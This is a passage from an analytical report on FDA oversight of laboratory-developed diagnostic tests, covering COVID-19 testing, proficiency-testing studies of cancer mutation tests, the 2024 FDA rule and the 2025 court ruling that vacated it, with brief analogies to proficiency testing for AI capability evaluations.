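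In the last week of February, groups of laboratories asked the FDA for permission to use their own tests without an EUA. On February 29 the agency partly agreed. A qualified laboratory could begin testing patients as soon as it had validated its test, if it notified the FDA and applied for an EUA within 15 business days. Shuren and Stenzel write that this put laboratories "on the honor system".

In August 2020 the health department went much further, announcing that the FDA could not require premarket review of any LDT, including those for COVID-19, without first going through formal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers public comments. The department's general counsel had written a memo questioning whether the FDA had any authority over LDTs, on the grounds that they are services rather than goods. The department withdrew the policy in November 2021 after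 new legal advice.

The rules for one kind of test thus changed three times in less than two years. These changes are the closest thing to an experiment in the history of LDT regulation, but their effects are hard to isolate because supplies, the virus and laboratories' experience were changing too.

The best evidence on test quality comes from the honour-system period. The FDA analysed the first 125 EUA requests that laboratories submitted for molecular tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, and found design or validation problems in 82 of them (66%). These figures appear in Shuren and Stenzel's article and in the FDA's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2023). One laboratory had validated its test so badly that a correct repeat of the validation gave a result that differed by a factor of 400, and the laboratory withdrew the test. Several laboratories that were already testing patients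 submitted no validation data.

Another example shows how a small study can mislead. An academic medical centre tried its assay on 12 positive samples and detected all 12. The FDA asked for 12 more, and the assay detected only five of them, bringing the total to 17 of 24, or 71%. An assay that detects 71% of positive samples has less than a 2% chance of detecting 12 in a row, so the first set was probably easier, perhaps because those samples contained more virus. Even if the samples had been equally difficult, 12 would have been too few, because a test that misses one infected person in five still has about a 7% chance of detecting all 12.

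A validation problem may only mean that a laboratory had not proved that its test worked, so the 66% figure does not mean that two-thirds of the tests were inaccurate. In most cases the FDA helped the laboratory fix the problem and allowed it to continue testing. Shuren and Stenzel report "similar problems" among commercial manufacturers but give no count, so the figures do not show that laboratories did worse than companies.

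### Did the requirement delay testing?

Critics drew a different lesson from the same months. The lack of testing at the start of the pandemic "can be directly linked" to the FDA's LDT policy, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* (2020). The blog belongs to Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, the law firm that wrote the 1992 petition against FDA control of in-house tests.

The charge is at least partly right, because until February 29 a laboratory with a working test could not legally use it on patients without an EUA, and the only authorized test was failing. But the CDC's failure was just as necessary to the shortage, because the requirement would have mattered much less if the first test had worked. That failure is also awkward for supporters of FDA review, since the FDA had authorized the faulty test. FDAnews' *Push for Wider Availability of COVID-19 Tests Gains Momentum*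 reports that two members of Congress complained to the FDA's commissioner about that authorization.

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital later found that the first 14 EUAs took an average of 17 days from submission to authorization (summarized in Alger, 2021, *Blueprint for regulating lab-developed diagnostic tests*). That is quick for a regulator, but it covers only part of the delay. It excludes the time laboratories spent preparing their applications, as well as laboratories that never applied. Shuren and Stenzel acknowledge that some laboratories suggested they would not develop a test because they thought the validation too burdensome.

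The FDA also ran a check that allowed a fairer comparison between laboratories and manufacturers. It sent developers with authorized tests a reference panel of samples, some containing known amounts of inactivated virus and others whose status it hid from them. The FDA used the panel to measure each test's limit of detection, the smallest amount of virus it could reliably find. For most tests, from laboratories and manufacturers alike, the limit was significantly worse than the developer had first reported, according to Alger. Some of the gap may have arisen because developers measured their samples in different ways, rather than because they exaggerated. Either way, buyers could not have used the developers' own figures to choose the most sensitive test. Taking part cost each laboratory between $1,800 and $7,800 and took about 14 hours of a technician's time.

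For AI evaluations, a comparable panel would be a set of models trained to have a dangerous skill at several known levels. A developer would run its evaluation on them without being told each model's level, and the lowest level that the evaluation reliably detected would be its limit of detection.

### VALID and VITAL

Members of Congress introduced two rival bills in March 2020. The 245-page VALID Act would have put kits and in-house tests into a single legal category, "in vitro clinical tests", and given the FDA clear authority over both. The seven-page VITAL Act would have left in-house tests under CLIA and asked an existing advisory committee to help update the CLIA rules.

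VALID proposed "technology certification" to avoid reviewing thousands of tests one at a time. As Alger describes it, a laboratory would submit data on the most complex test it ran, and the FDA would examine that test in detail as representative of how the laboratory designed and validated all its tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests* adds that this route was for moderate-risk tests and that one certificate would cover a group of similar tests. The approach assumes that a laboratory that validates its most complex test well will take equal care with the rest, which is plausible for measurement errors but less so for clinical claims. The KIF6 test was technically simple, and a review of the laboratory's most complex test might not have revealed that the gene variant had no connection with heart disease.

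In 2022, supporters tried to attach VALID to the law that renews the fees companies pay for FDA reviews, but Congress left it out. The FDA had endorsed the bill, according to Akin Gump's *FDA’s Proposed Rule on Laboratory Developed Tests* (2023), and after its defeat the agency turned to writing its own rule.

### Prenatal screening for rare disorders

By then a new example, prenatal blood tests, had drawn attention to in-house tests. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the pregnancy, which laboratories can search for signs of genetic disorders. The tests were first used for fairly common conditions such as Down's syndrome, for which they work well. The Association for Molecular Pathology had defended them in 2015 by citing a false positive rate of 0.08% and an economic analysis in which they reduced risky follow-up procedures by 60%.

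Companies then added much rarer disorders, in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that positive results for a group of these disorders were wrong about 85% of the time. Rarity explains much of this. If a disorder affects one pregnancy in 4,000, and a test finds every case but wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy pregnancies, four out of five positive results will still be wrong. The same would be true of an FDA-approved kit with the same error rate.

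A regulator could have changed the companies' marketing. Doctors are supposed to confirm a positive screening result with a diagnostic test, such as an analysis of fluid from the womb. But the newspaper found that patients and doctors were making decisions on the screening result alone because of companies' claims. The FDA can act against false or misleading labels on medical devices, but it generally had not done so for LDTs. It responded in April 2022 by warning the public that screening results cannot diagnose a disorder, and that some women had ended pregnancies without a confirming test. In its 2023 proposal, the agency repeated the 85% figure as though it applied to prenatal screening in general, which makes the tests for more common conditions seem much worse than they are.

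### The October 2023 proposal

On October 3, 2023, the FDA proposed adding "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of a diagnostic product and phasing out its hands-off policy over four years. The agency estimated that about half of LDTs would still not need premarket review.

The proposal in the Federal Register collects the FDA's evidence from the previous decade. In a 2016 case, a genetic test wrongly indicated that a healthy person had a dangerous heart-rhythm disorder. Doctors implanted a defibrillator, which gave the patient unnecessary and potentially fatal shocks. In several other cases, laboratories asked the FDA to authorize a test, failed to meet its requirements, and sold the test as an LDT anyway. These included a test for Alzheimer's disease with too little validation data, a test that missed many cases of Fabry disease (a rare inherited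 condition), and the KIF6 test.

The rejected tests are some of the strongest evidence in the proposal because laboratories could still offer them after an independent reviewer had found the evidence for them inadequate. These cases cast doubt on the usual defence of in-house testing, which is that a qualified director will not release a test that doesn't work.

The FDA's estimate of the benefits was much less certain. The agency valued the harm that the rule would prevent at between $2.67 billion and $86.01 billion a year, and put the cost to laboratories at between $2.52 billion and $19.45 billion. The highest benefit estimate is 32 times the lowest, which is well below the FDA's central cost estimate of $5.87 billion. To narrow the range, the agency would have needed to know how often in-house tests give wrong results and how often those results hurt someone.

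### What case reports cannot show

Case reports can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is. The FDA had no list of LDTs, so it did not know how many there were in total. Its cases also included only errors that someone had noticed and reported. The agency conceded that the complaints it received were "anecdotal" and that it had not confirmed all of them.

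Defenders of laboratories had the same difficulty showing that errors were rare. The Association for Molecular Pathology calculated an error rate of 0.016% for a Lyme disease test, based on eight reported false positives among at least 50,000 tests. This calculation counts every result as correct unless someone reported it as wrong. But patients with a false positive may take the treatment and never learn that they did not have the disease.

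A list of bad LDTs cannot show that kits fail less often, either. The association pointed out that FDA-cleared Lyme tests also produce many false positives, and that the FDA-approved blood test for prostate cancer had led to many unnecessary biopsies. In June 2020 The Dark Report (2020), a laboratory trade publication, wrote that a federal laboratory had checked FDA-authorized COVID-19 antibody tests and found that 73% did not meet the FDA's own requirements. By the end of 2021 the FDA had received more than 18,000 reports of problems with COVID-19 tests of all kinds, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Nobody could calculate error rates for LDTs and kits from those reports without knowing how many tests of each kind people had taken. A fair comparison requires many laboratories to test the same samples, some with kits and some with their own methods.

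## 2017 to 2024: were in-house tests less accurate than kits?

For three well-studied cancer genes, in-house tests were about as accurate as approved kits. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) could compare them because laboratories using either kind had tested the same samples in its proficiency programme. Laboratories did much worse in a later study with harder samples, where nearly half made five or more errors. The results are compatible, although CAP and the FDA drew opposite conclusions about in-house testing from them.

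### The same samples for everyone

*Comparison of laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved assays for BRAF, EGFR, and KRAS* (Kim, Bartley and colleagues, 2018) pooled 6,897 answers that laboratories had sent to CAP about 35 samples. The laboratories reported whether each sample carried a mutation in BRAF, EGFR or KRAS, which doctors check before choosing certain cancer drugs. For the three genes combined, in-house tests and FDA-approved kits both gave the right answer more than 97% of the time. One kind of test occasionally did better on a particular mutation, but neither was consistently more accurate.

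However, more than 60% of the laboratories that used an approved kit had modified it, by testing other types of specimen, accepting samples with fewer tumour cells or using different instruments. The study therefore largely compared modified kits, which count as in-house tests, with other in-house tests. It is good evidence that laboratories can modify a kit and still get accurate results, but weaker evidence about kits used exactly as the FDA approved them. Because modification was so common, a law covering every LDT would have applied to most users of these approved kits.

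Moncur, Bartley and colleagues (2019), in *Performance comparison of different analytic methods in proficiency testing for mutations*, sorted the same 6,897 answers by method, so their study is not an independent check. Laboratories that named no commercial kit were right in 2,913 of 3,001 cases (97%), and their accuracy hardly varied between the three genes. Of the 26 commercial kits that laboratories reported using, 23 were more than 95% accurate. The best results came from next-generation sequencing, in which a machine reads huge numbers of short DNA fragments and software pieces them together and lists the mutations. Laboratories that used it were right in 165 of 166 cases.

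The same study found that laboratories set widely different minimums for the proportion of tumour cells in a sample. The minimum matters because healthy cells dilute the mutation. A cell normally has two copies of a gene, and often only one of them is mutated in a tumour cell. If a fifth of the cells in a sample come from the tumour, about 10% of the gene copies carry the mutation. If a tenth do, only about 5% carry it. A laboratory whose test can detect a mutation only when at least 10% of the copies carry it will therefore miss mutations if it accepts samples with a tenth tumour cells. Proficiency testing will not expose this mistake if all its samples contain plenty of mutated DNA.

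Both studies came from CAP's Molecular Oncology Committee, which also provides the proficiency testing. CAP represents pathologists, many of whom run laboratories that build their own tests, so it had reason to welcome the result. It had little room to bias the scoring, since each answer either matched the known contents of the sample or did not. The choice of samples matters more, because nearly everyone would score highly if most of the samples were easy.

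### Thirty-six mutations, 21 laboratories

Panitumumab, sold as Vectibix, treats colorectal cancer that has spread. It does not work if the tumour has certain mutations in KRAS or a related gene, NRAS, so doctors test for these first. A patient with a false negative result may receive a useless drug, delaying better treatment.

A group of drug companies, laboratories, insurers and patient organizations chose this decision for a trial of in-house tests, the Sustainable Predictive Oncology Therapeutics and Diagnostics (SPOT/Dx) pilot. *Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance for Oncology Therapeutics* (Pfeifer et al., 2022) reports the results. The pilot used 36 KRAS and NRAS mutations, each present in either 5% or 15% of the gene copies. All the laboratories used their own next-generation sequencing tests.

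The samples came in two forms. For the "wet" samples, technicians edited mutations into human cells and preserved the cells in wax, as a hospital would preserve a piece of tumour. The laboratory then carried out the whole test, from extracting the DNA to reporting the mutations. For the "dry" samples, each laboratory sequenced an ordinary cell line and sent in the data file. A contractor added mutations to the file and returned it, and the laboratory ran it through its own software. A laboratory that missed the same mutation in both forms probably had a software problem, because the dry version tested only the software.

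All 21 laboratories tested the wet samples, and 19 of them also analysed the dry ones. Of those 19, seven reported every mutation correctly, three made between one and four errors, and nine made five or more. Most of the errors were false negatives.

*Diagnostic Quality Assurance Pilot* (Allen, Aronson and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper by members and observers of the pilot's steering committee, reports that the errors were concentrated in two kinds of mutation. Some involved mutations present at close to the lowest level a laboratory's test could detect. Others involved changes to two or three neighbouring DNA letters (multinucleotide variants). In a KRAS example from a College of American Pathologists webinar (2022), two neighbouring Gs become TA. Software that examines one letter at a time may discard this change as noise or report it as two separate mutations, neither of which has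 the real mutation's effect on the protein. Laboratories missed such variants in the dry files too, so the pilot's organizers suspected outdated or badly configured software.

Not all errors would have harmed a patient. If a laboratory reports a KRAS mutation but gives it the wrong name, the doctor will still know not to prescribe panitumumab. The pilot did not collect the reports that laboratories would have sent to doctors, so it could not determine how many patients would have received the wrong treatment. Still, one clinician on the steering committee said, "I don't know what to do now, and I'm not sure who to trust."

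### Was it a fair comparison with the kit?

In its final rule of May 2024, the FDA called the pilot "one of the only true head-to-head comparisons" between in-house tests and an approved kit, and concluded that the in-house tests were less accurate. The kit was Illumina's Praxis Extended RAS Panel, which the FDA had approved for choosing which patients to treat with panitumumab.

The pilot compared the laboratories' results with the kit's specifications, so it was only loosely a "head-to-head" comparison. According to Allen and colleagues, none of the participating laboratories used the kit, which was not on sale in the United States until they had finished. Illumina's own laboratory received the samples only in a preliminary round, in which it and three expert laboratories checked that the samples were suitable. The pilot therefore does not show how well 19 ordinary hospital laboratories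 would have done with the kit. Judging by Kim and colleagues' survey, some of them would probably have modified it.

The pilot's backers had commercial interests. Amgen, which makes panitumumab, benefits if laboratories identify the right patients for the drug. Illumina, which makes the kit, benefits if laboratories lose confidence in their own tests and buy a kit. The two companies jointly proposed the kit as the standard, and a drug company paid to develop the reference samples. But the pilot had some independence from these companies, because CAP recruited the laboratories and ran it, and specialists in molecular pathology guided its technical design.

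Allen and colleagues also summarize the results more favorably than the journal article does, writing that about two-thirds of the laboratories performed comparably with the kit. That is hard to reconcile with the article, in which only ten of the 19 laboratories made fewer than five errors.

### CAP marks the papers again

CAP's committee then rescored the pilot using its proficiency testing methods. In *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis and College of American Pathologists Proficiency Testing* (2024), Zehir, Nardi and colleagues separated the single-letter mutations from the multinucleotide variants and adjusted for what they considered confounding conditions. They compared the detection rates with those in CAP's programmes from 2019 to 2022.

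| Type of mutation | Pilot, rescored | CAP programmes, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-letter | 716 of 740 (96.8%) | 2,671 of 2,748 (97.2%) |
| Multinucleotide | 129 of 159 (81.1%) | 1,853 of 2,019 (91.8%) |

The pilot's laboratories did as well as CAP's much larger group on single-letter mutations, but they missed almost one in five multinucleotide variants. Zehir and colleagues say that nobody has ever seen some of these variants in a patient, and conclude that the pilot's results should not influence policy on cancer testing in general.

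In 2022, laboratories in CAP's programmes detected five multinucleotide variants in 1,161 of 1,193 answers (97.3%), a higher rate than for the full four years. If the four-year total includes those answers, the rate for the earlier years was only about 84%, close to the pilot's 81%. Laboratories may have fixed their software, or CAP may have sent out easier samples in 2022. If laboratories did fix their software, the pilot had found a real weakness that was common at the time, and harder samples were a good way to expose it.

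Critics also objected to the low levels of mutated DNA in the pilot's samples. Harada and Mackinnon (2024) argue that the pilot underestimated laboratories' performance because most of them were working close to their limits of detection. But they also call such samples crucial, since real specimens are often small and contain little mutated DNA. In a discussion summarized by Allen and colleagues, the pilot's leaders replied that they had counted an error only if the mutation was above the laboratory's own stated limit, so by their account laboratories were failing to meet their own specifications. Another participant added that for many treatable mutations, 10% to 15% of clinical samples contain between 5% and 10% mutated DNA.

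The argument about rarity is stronger, but it has limits. The pilot's organizers took the list of mutations from the kit, whose purpose was to identify patients who would not benefit from the drug. They did not choose the mutations to catch laboratories out. Missing a variant that almost never occurs will harm almost nobody, but a laboratory whose software mishandles all multinucleotide variants will miss the more common ones as well.

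The College of American Pathologists (CAP) used the reanalysis in the political dispute. On October 2, 2023, the day before the FDA published its proposed rule, CAP issued a press release, *CAP Molecular Proficiency Testing Programs Demonstrate Accurate Clinical Cancer Sequencing Results* (2023), in which Neal Lindeman, one of the reanalysis's lead authors, said there was "no meaningful benefit for additional assessment from a third party" in laboratories that used CAP's testing. CAP is a leading provider of both proficiency testing and accreditation, so a new outside reviewer would compete with its services.

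### How a 94% average can hide poor laboratories

Laboratories in the rescored pilot had 899 chances to detect a mutation and succeeded in 845, or 94%. The overall rate was this high even though nine of the 19 laboratories made five or more errors, because some laboratories were more accurate than others.

If each laboratory had the same 6% chance of missing any mutation, and missing one made it no more likely to miss another, its chance of getting all 36 right would be 0.94^36, or about 11%. Its chance of making five or more errors would be about 6%. The expected numbers among 19 laboratories would be as follows.

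| Errors | Expected by chance | Pilot, as first published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 laboratories | 7 laboratories |
| One to four | 16 | 3 |
| Five or more | 1 | 9 |

Chance alone would have put most laboratories in the middle row, but in the pilot most were at the extremes. The most likely explanation is that some laboratories missed mutations repeatedly and others hardly ever did.

These results are consistent with the 94% average. Nine laboratories made at least five errors each and three made at least one each, for a total of at least 48 errors. The reanalysis counted 54 misses. If the nine weaker laboratories detected slightly under 90% of the mutations and the other ten detected about 99%, the overall rate would be about 94%.

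This calculation mixes two sets of data, because the 94% comes from CAP's adjusted results and the number of laboratories comes from the original ones. The 899 results also average about 45 per laboratory rather than 36. With 45 results each, if errors were random, about 6% of laboratories would have a perfect score and about 13% would make five or more errors, which is still far from the 37% and 47% in the pilot.

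The evidence for clustering does not depend on the adjusted average, either. No single error rate can explain why 37% of laboratories got all 36 mutations right while 47% made five or more errors. An error rate of about 2.7% would produce that many perfect scores by chance, but fewer than one laboratory in 100 would then make five or more errors. A rate of about 12.5% would put 47% of laboratories at five or more errors, but fewer than one in 100 would be perfect. If some mutations were harder for everyone, perfect scores would be even rarer. The FDA noted that eight of the 19 laboratories had perfect results in CAP's reanalysis, compared with seven originally, so the large group of perfect scores remained after the adjustments.

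Software faults would produce this kind of clustering. A program that cannot recognize multinucleotide variants will miss them every time, so one fault may cause five or six errors. The laboratory can correct all of them by fixing the program, but until it does, every patient with such a variant will get the same wrong answer, and repeating the test in the same laboratory will not help.

The same thing can happen in AI evaluations. If a developer's harness stops any command that runs for more than a minute, the model will fail every task that needs a longer-running command. An average over many developers would barely show the problem, but that developer could conclude that its model lacked a dangerous skill. A proficiency scheme for AI evaluators would therefore need to publish results for each evaluator and each type of task.

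Chance alone can produce errors at many laboratories, even when the errors are not clustered. *The Italian external quality assessment for RAS testing in colorectal carcinoma* describes a scheme that sent ten tumour samples to 88 centres. In the first round 32 centres failed, 23 because of at least one wrong result and nine because they missed the deadline. The error rate was 3% for an older sequencing method and 1.3% for a newer one. If those rates apply to each sample, a centre with a 3% error rate has about a 26% chance of at least one mistake in ten samples, which matches the share of centres that reported a wrong result (23 of 88, or 26%). Chance could therefore explain most of these failures. In the second round 23 of the 32 passed. An organizer needs either more samples or repeated rounds to tell a bad laboratory from an unlucky one.

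Average accuracy is also less informative for in-house tests than for kits. *"Interchangeability" of PD-L1 immunohistochemistry assays*, a meta-analysis of tests that stain tumour tissue to help choose immunotherapy, explains why. If laboratories follow a kit's instructions, they are all running the same test, so its measured accuracy should apply to any of them. Two laboratories' in-house tests often differ in how long staff heat the tissue or how much they dilute the antibody, even if both use the same antibody and machine. The average accuracy of "LDTs" therefore describes a mixture of designs, and a particular laboratory's test may be much better or worse.

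Doctors usually can't find out which laboratories perform poorly. Inspectors see a laboratory's proficiency results, but Allen and colleagues report that the public generally does not. The pilot's organizers also kept the laboratories' names secret, even from the steering committee, because they feared that few would volunteer otherwise. A doctor who read the results therefore couldn't tell whether their own hospital's laboratory was among those that had missed many mutations.

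### What the comparisons leave out

Laboratories in a proficiency scheme know the organizers are grading them, so staff may take more care than they do with patients' specimens, even though the rules forbid it. This probably inflates the absolute accuracy figures more than it distorts the comparison between kits and in-house tests, since users of both have the same incentive. The scheme also tests the laboratory as a whole. CAP's 2022 webinar lists swapped and mislabelled samples among the causes of errors, which can happen with even a well-designed test.

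Another problem with the pilot was that it relied on volunteers. CAP recruited them from laboratories already enrolled in its sequencing programme, although it chose a mixture of academic and community laboratories with different equipment. Laboratories that expected to do badly had little reason to volunteer, so quality may have varied more across the country as a whole.

All of these studies also concern genes for which a proficiency scheme exists, but many in-house tests have no such scheme. For those tests, according to the FDA's final rule, CLIA requires a laboratory only to check accuracy at least twice a year. The laboratory can split a patient's sample with another laboratory that runs the same test and compare the results, although this won't reveal a mistake that both laboratories make. The laboratory's director decides how many samples to use and how close the results must be,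 so one sample may be enough.

There is some evidence about this wider group of tests, and it is less favorable. New York State told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved because of problems such as design flaws and inadequate validation data. At a December 2020 meeting about the SPOT/Dx pilot, one insurer's representative said the insurer was refusing to pay for half of the tests whose validation it reviewed. As with the faulty COVID-19 submissions, a rejected application does not prove that the test was inaccurate, and neither reviewer gave a comparable figure for kits. But the rejections suggest that tests for the well-studied cancer genes are not typical, and that laboratories often put less work into validation than an outside reviewer would expect.

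Most importantly, proficiency testing does not assess clinical validity. Drug trials had already established that BRAF, EGFR and KRAS mutations matter to treatment, but a laboratory could have scored just as well in a scheme for the KIF6 variant, whose clinical validity had not been established.

An accurate test can still fall behind the medical evidence. From 2008 doctors used mutations in exon 2, one section of the KRAS gene, to predict whether drugs like panitumumab would work. *How close are we to standardised extended RAS gene mutation testing* (Richman, Fairley and colleagues, 2016) describes later evidence that NRAS mutations matter too. A laboratory that still checked only exon 2 could find every mutation there and yet clear patients for a drug that would not help them. This could happen as easily with a kit as with an in-house test. To find out which kind of test leads to better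 decisions, researchers would have to follow the patients whose treatment depended on the results, and none of these studies did so.

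## 2024 to 2025: the FDA rule and the ruling that struck it down

On May 6, 2024, after receiving more than 6,500 comments, the FDA published its final rule on LDTs. The agency's regulations already classed diagnostic products as devices, and the rule's binding text added only the ten words proposed in 2023: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA held that this did not change the law, because Congress's definition of a device had never depended on who made it. The practical change was in the long explanation accompanying the rule, where the agency announced that it would end its hands-off policy in five stages over four years.

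| Start | What the FDA would expect of laboratories |
|---|---|
| May 6, 2025 | Reports of serious harm, malfunctions and corrections; complaint files |
| May 6, 2026 | Registration, a list of their tests, labelling, rules for clinical studies |
| May 6, 2027 | Quality systems, including controls on how they design tests |
| November 6, 2027 | Premarket review of high-risk tests |
| May 6, 2028 | Premarket review of other tests that need it |

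A laboratory that applied for review by the deadline could keep offering its test while the FDA considered the application.

The FDA put reporting first because it wanted to learn quickly which tests were going wrong. It gave the example of biotin, a vitamin that some people take in high doses and that many antibody-based tests use in their chemistry. The agency discovered from several kit makers' reports that the supplements were causing wrong results, and the makers redesigned their tests. Some in-house tests may have had the same fault, but the FDA could not trace them because it had no list of in-house tests. CLIA requires a laboratory to investigate only its own complaints, and a single laboratory may never see enough cases to notice such a pattern.

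The third stage was to apply the FDA's quality rules, including those on design, which CLIA inspectors pay less attention to. In 1990 the FDA had reported that design errors caused 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary device recalls between 1983 and 1989. Kit makers must therefore write down what a test has to do, show that the finished test does it, and check that it meets users' needs. The FDA accepted that CLIA overlapped with some of its quality rules, and planned to waive part of them for tests that stayed within one laboratory.

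### The exceptions

The largest exception covered tests already in use. Laboratories could keep offering them without premarket review or most of the quality rules, but would still have to report harm, list the tests and send the FDA their labelling, with a summary of the validation. The agency's 2023 proposal did not exempt these tests. The agency added the exception after laboratories wrote that they would drop safe tests, or close, rather than pay for compliance. It also worried about patients whose doctors were tracking a disease over time, because results from two laboratories' tests are not always comparable.

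The exemption would end if a laboratory changed a test substantially, for example by using it for a new purpose or by adding machine learning to the software that interprets it. This gave laboratories a reason to keep an old test even if they knew of a better method, since switching could require an application to the FDA.

A second exception covered new tests for unmet needs, if the laboratory belonged to a health system and ran the test only for that system's patients. A need counted as unmet if no authorized kit existed, if the existing one did not suit the patient, or if the patient could not get it. The newborn herpes screening that Kirby and Arnaout describe might have qualified, since the cleared test is for visible sores. A test would not have qualified just for being cheaper or more accurate than an adequate kit. If the FDA later authorized a kit that met the need, the in-house test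 would have lost its exemption.

The FDA had expected existing programmes to cover tests for rare diseases, but commenters pointed out that only six diagnostic tests had come through its special route for rare-disease devices in more than 30 years. That route allows no more than 8,000 tests a year nationwide, counting everyone tested, not just those found to have the disease.

The agency limited the second exception to health systems because a doctor there can easily question a result. One hospital laboratory director told the FDA that clinicians asked the laboratory three to ten questions a week. Another described patients whose samples had gone to both the hospital's laboratory and a distant commercial one, often with inconsistent results. The hospital could investigate by taking a new sample and talking to the doctor, while the commercial laboratory often never learned of the problem.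 Both directors had an interest in the exception, but they described the same safeguard that had justified leaving laboratories alone in 1976.

The rule would exempt tests that still resembled those of 1976 from every requirement. To qualify, a test had to rely on manual work by specialists, use components that suppliers could legally sell for clinical use, and stay within one laboratory. The FDA also exempted tissue-matching tests for transplants, forensic tests, and tests that the military and veterans' health services ran for their own patients. Tests that New York State had approved would be exempt from federal premarket review but not from the other requirements.

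All these exceptions described how the FDA intended to use its enforcement discretion, and it could revise them. The FDA also insisted that an exempt test was still illegal if it lacked a required authorization, so a hospital could follow the policy exactly and still be breaking the law in the agency's view.

### Counting tests, costs and benefits

The FDA had no list of LDTs, so it had to estimate how many there were. In *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, the economic analysis released with the rule, the agency started with 11,808 laboratories from a federal registry. It used New York's records to estimate what share of laboratories made their own tests, and assumed that the rest of the country was similar. This gave 1,181 laboratories, about one in ten. At an average of about 67 tests each, they would have 79,114 tests in use, and the agency expected about 10,013 new ones a year.

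The average number of tests per laboratory was the weakest part of this estimate. Commenters' figures ranged from 13 to 310. The FDA calculated a weighted average of 69 from the new figures but kept its original 67. If the true average were 310, the same 1,181 laboratories would have about 366,000 tests.

The FDA estimated the rule's total cost at $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion over two decades. Its central estimate was $1.29 billion a year, at a 7% discount rate. Premarket review and quality systems accounted for most of the cost. Preparing a single application would cost a laboratory about $250,000 to $4.5 million, so the FDA expected laboratories to abandon tests for small groups of patients if those tests required an application.

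The estimate of benefits was $3.51 billion a year, within a range from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion. Most of this was harm to patients that the rule would prevent, and the rest was money that patients and insurers would no longer spend on bad tests. The FDA concentrated on a few broad groups of diseases that account for most of the harm from misdiagnosis in the United States. In simplified form, the health part of the calculation was

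*B* = *H* × *a* × *s* × *p* × *e*

where *H* is the yearly harm from misdiagnosis in money terms, *a* is the share that arises when laboratories analyse samples, *s* is the share of tests that are LDTs, *p* reflects how many of those LDTs are "problematic", and *e* is the share of the resulting harm that FDA oversight would prevent. By "problematic" the FDA meant unsafe or ineffective, including tests that laboratories promoted with false claims.

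Commenters disputed all four fractions. Because the fractions are multiplied, modest doubts about each make the result very uncertain. If the highest plausible value of each is only 1.8 times the lowest, the highest product is more than ten times the lowest. The fraction *p* matters most because it depends on how often in-house tests are bad, and the studies that compared laboratories had covered only a few well-understood genes.

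The estimates had also changed a great deal in seven months. FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Regulatory Impact Analysis (Proposed Rule)* (2023) gave central estimates of $31.41 billion a year in benefits and $5.87 billion in costs. By the final rule, the benefits had fallen by 89% and the costs by 78%. The new exceptions explain part of the drop, since a rule that leaves most existing tests alone costs less and prevents less harm. But a benefit estimate that shrank this much is a weak basis for claiming that the rule was worth its cost.

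The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024), a consumer group that supported the rule, thought it struck the best balance of the options the FDA had considered, which included a faster or slower phase-in and almost no exemptions. The laboratories that later sued argued that the FDA had understated the costs by several orders of magnitude, according to FDA Law Blog's *Ten Words We Won’t Miss* (2025). If they meant that literally, it is hard to believe, because an error of even two orders of magnitude would put the cost at $129 billion a year, or about $109 million for each affected laboratory.

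### A device or a service

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, which represents laboratory companies, sued the FDA in federal court in Texas within weeks of the rule. The Association for Molecular Pathology and Michael Laposata, a pathologist, brought a second suit, and Judge Sean Jordan decided the two together. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the second suit came from Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, the firm that had written the 1992 petition (Gonzalez, 2025, *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*).

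The dispute was over the legal definition of a device. The definition includes instruments, machines, implants, any "in vitro reagent" and any "other similar or related article", as well as components and accessories. The item must also be intended for a purpose such as diagnosing disease.

The FDA argued that reagents and instruments that work together to produce a diagnosis form a device, whoever puts them together. Its regulations had long described diagnostic products as "reagents, instruments, and systems", and it regarded an in-house test as such a system. Vanderbilt's melanoma test shows why this is plausible. If a company had boxed the test's chemicals with instructions for the machine and the cut-off, everyone would have agreed that the kit was a device. The patient's DNA would go through the same steps either way, and a badly chosen cut-off would do the same harm.

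The laboratories replied that they bought devices and used them to provide a professional service. Trained staff examine a sample and send the doctor a report, and no test leaves the building. The laboratories accepted that the FDA could regulate the instruments and reagents they bought, but argued that combining these into a procedure did not manufacture another device, just as a hospital does not manufacture one by writing a treatment protocol that uses several machines.

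### Judge Jordan's ruling

Until 2024, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference would have given the FDA some help. Courts had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, less than two months after the FDA published its rule. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has held it consistently. That did not help the FDA much, because Judge Jordan found that the agency had first claimed power over in-house tests in 1992, 16 years after the Medical Device Amendments.

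On March 31, 2025, the judge ruled for the laboratories. He began with the text, reasoning that everything on the statute's list, from "instrument" to "in vitro reagent", is a physical object. An "article" in ordinary English is also a material thing, so "other similar or related article" adds only more objects of the same general kind. A laboratory's procedure for getting information from a sample is not an object, although the staff use objects to carry it out. The FDA could not rely on the word "systems" to cover such procedures, because that word came from its own regulation and an agency cannot enlarge a law by regulation.

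The judge compared laboratory tests with X-rays and surgery. An X-ray machine is a device, but a radiologist who takes and interprets an image has performed a service. A surgeon may use devices such as a scalpel, a monitor and an implant, but the operation itself is not a device. If using several devices together for a medical purpose created a new one, the FDA could claim power over much of ordinary medicine. The judge did not think the FDA's lawyers had found a principle that would cover in-house tests but exclude operations.

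The judge then turned to CLIA. Congress first passed a law on clinical laboratories in 1967 and replaced it with a much stronger one in 1988. These laws refer to laboratories' examinations and procedures, and assign their oversight to the agency now called CMS. If the 1976 device amendments had already put every in-house test under the FDA's stricter system, it would be strange for Congress to create a second system without mentioning the first. The judge concluded that Congress had chosen to regulate laboratory services separately from medical products.

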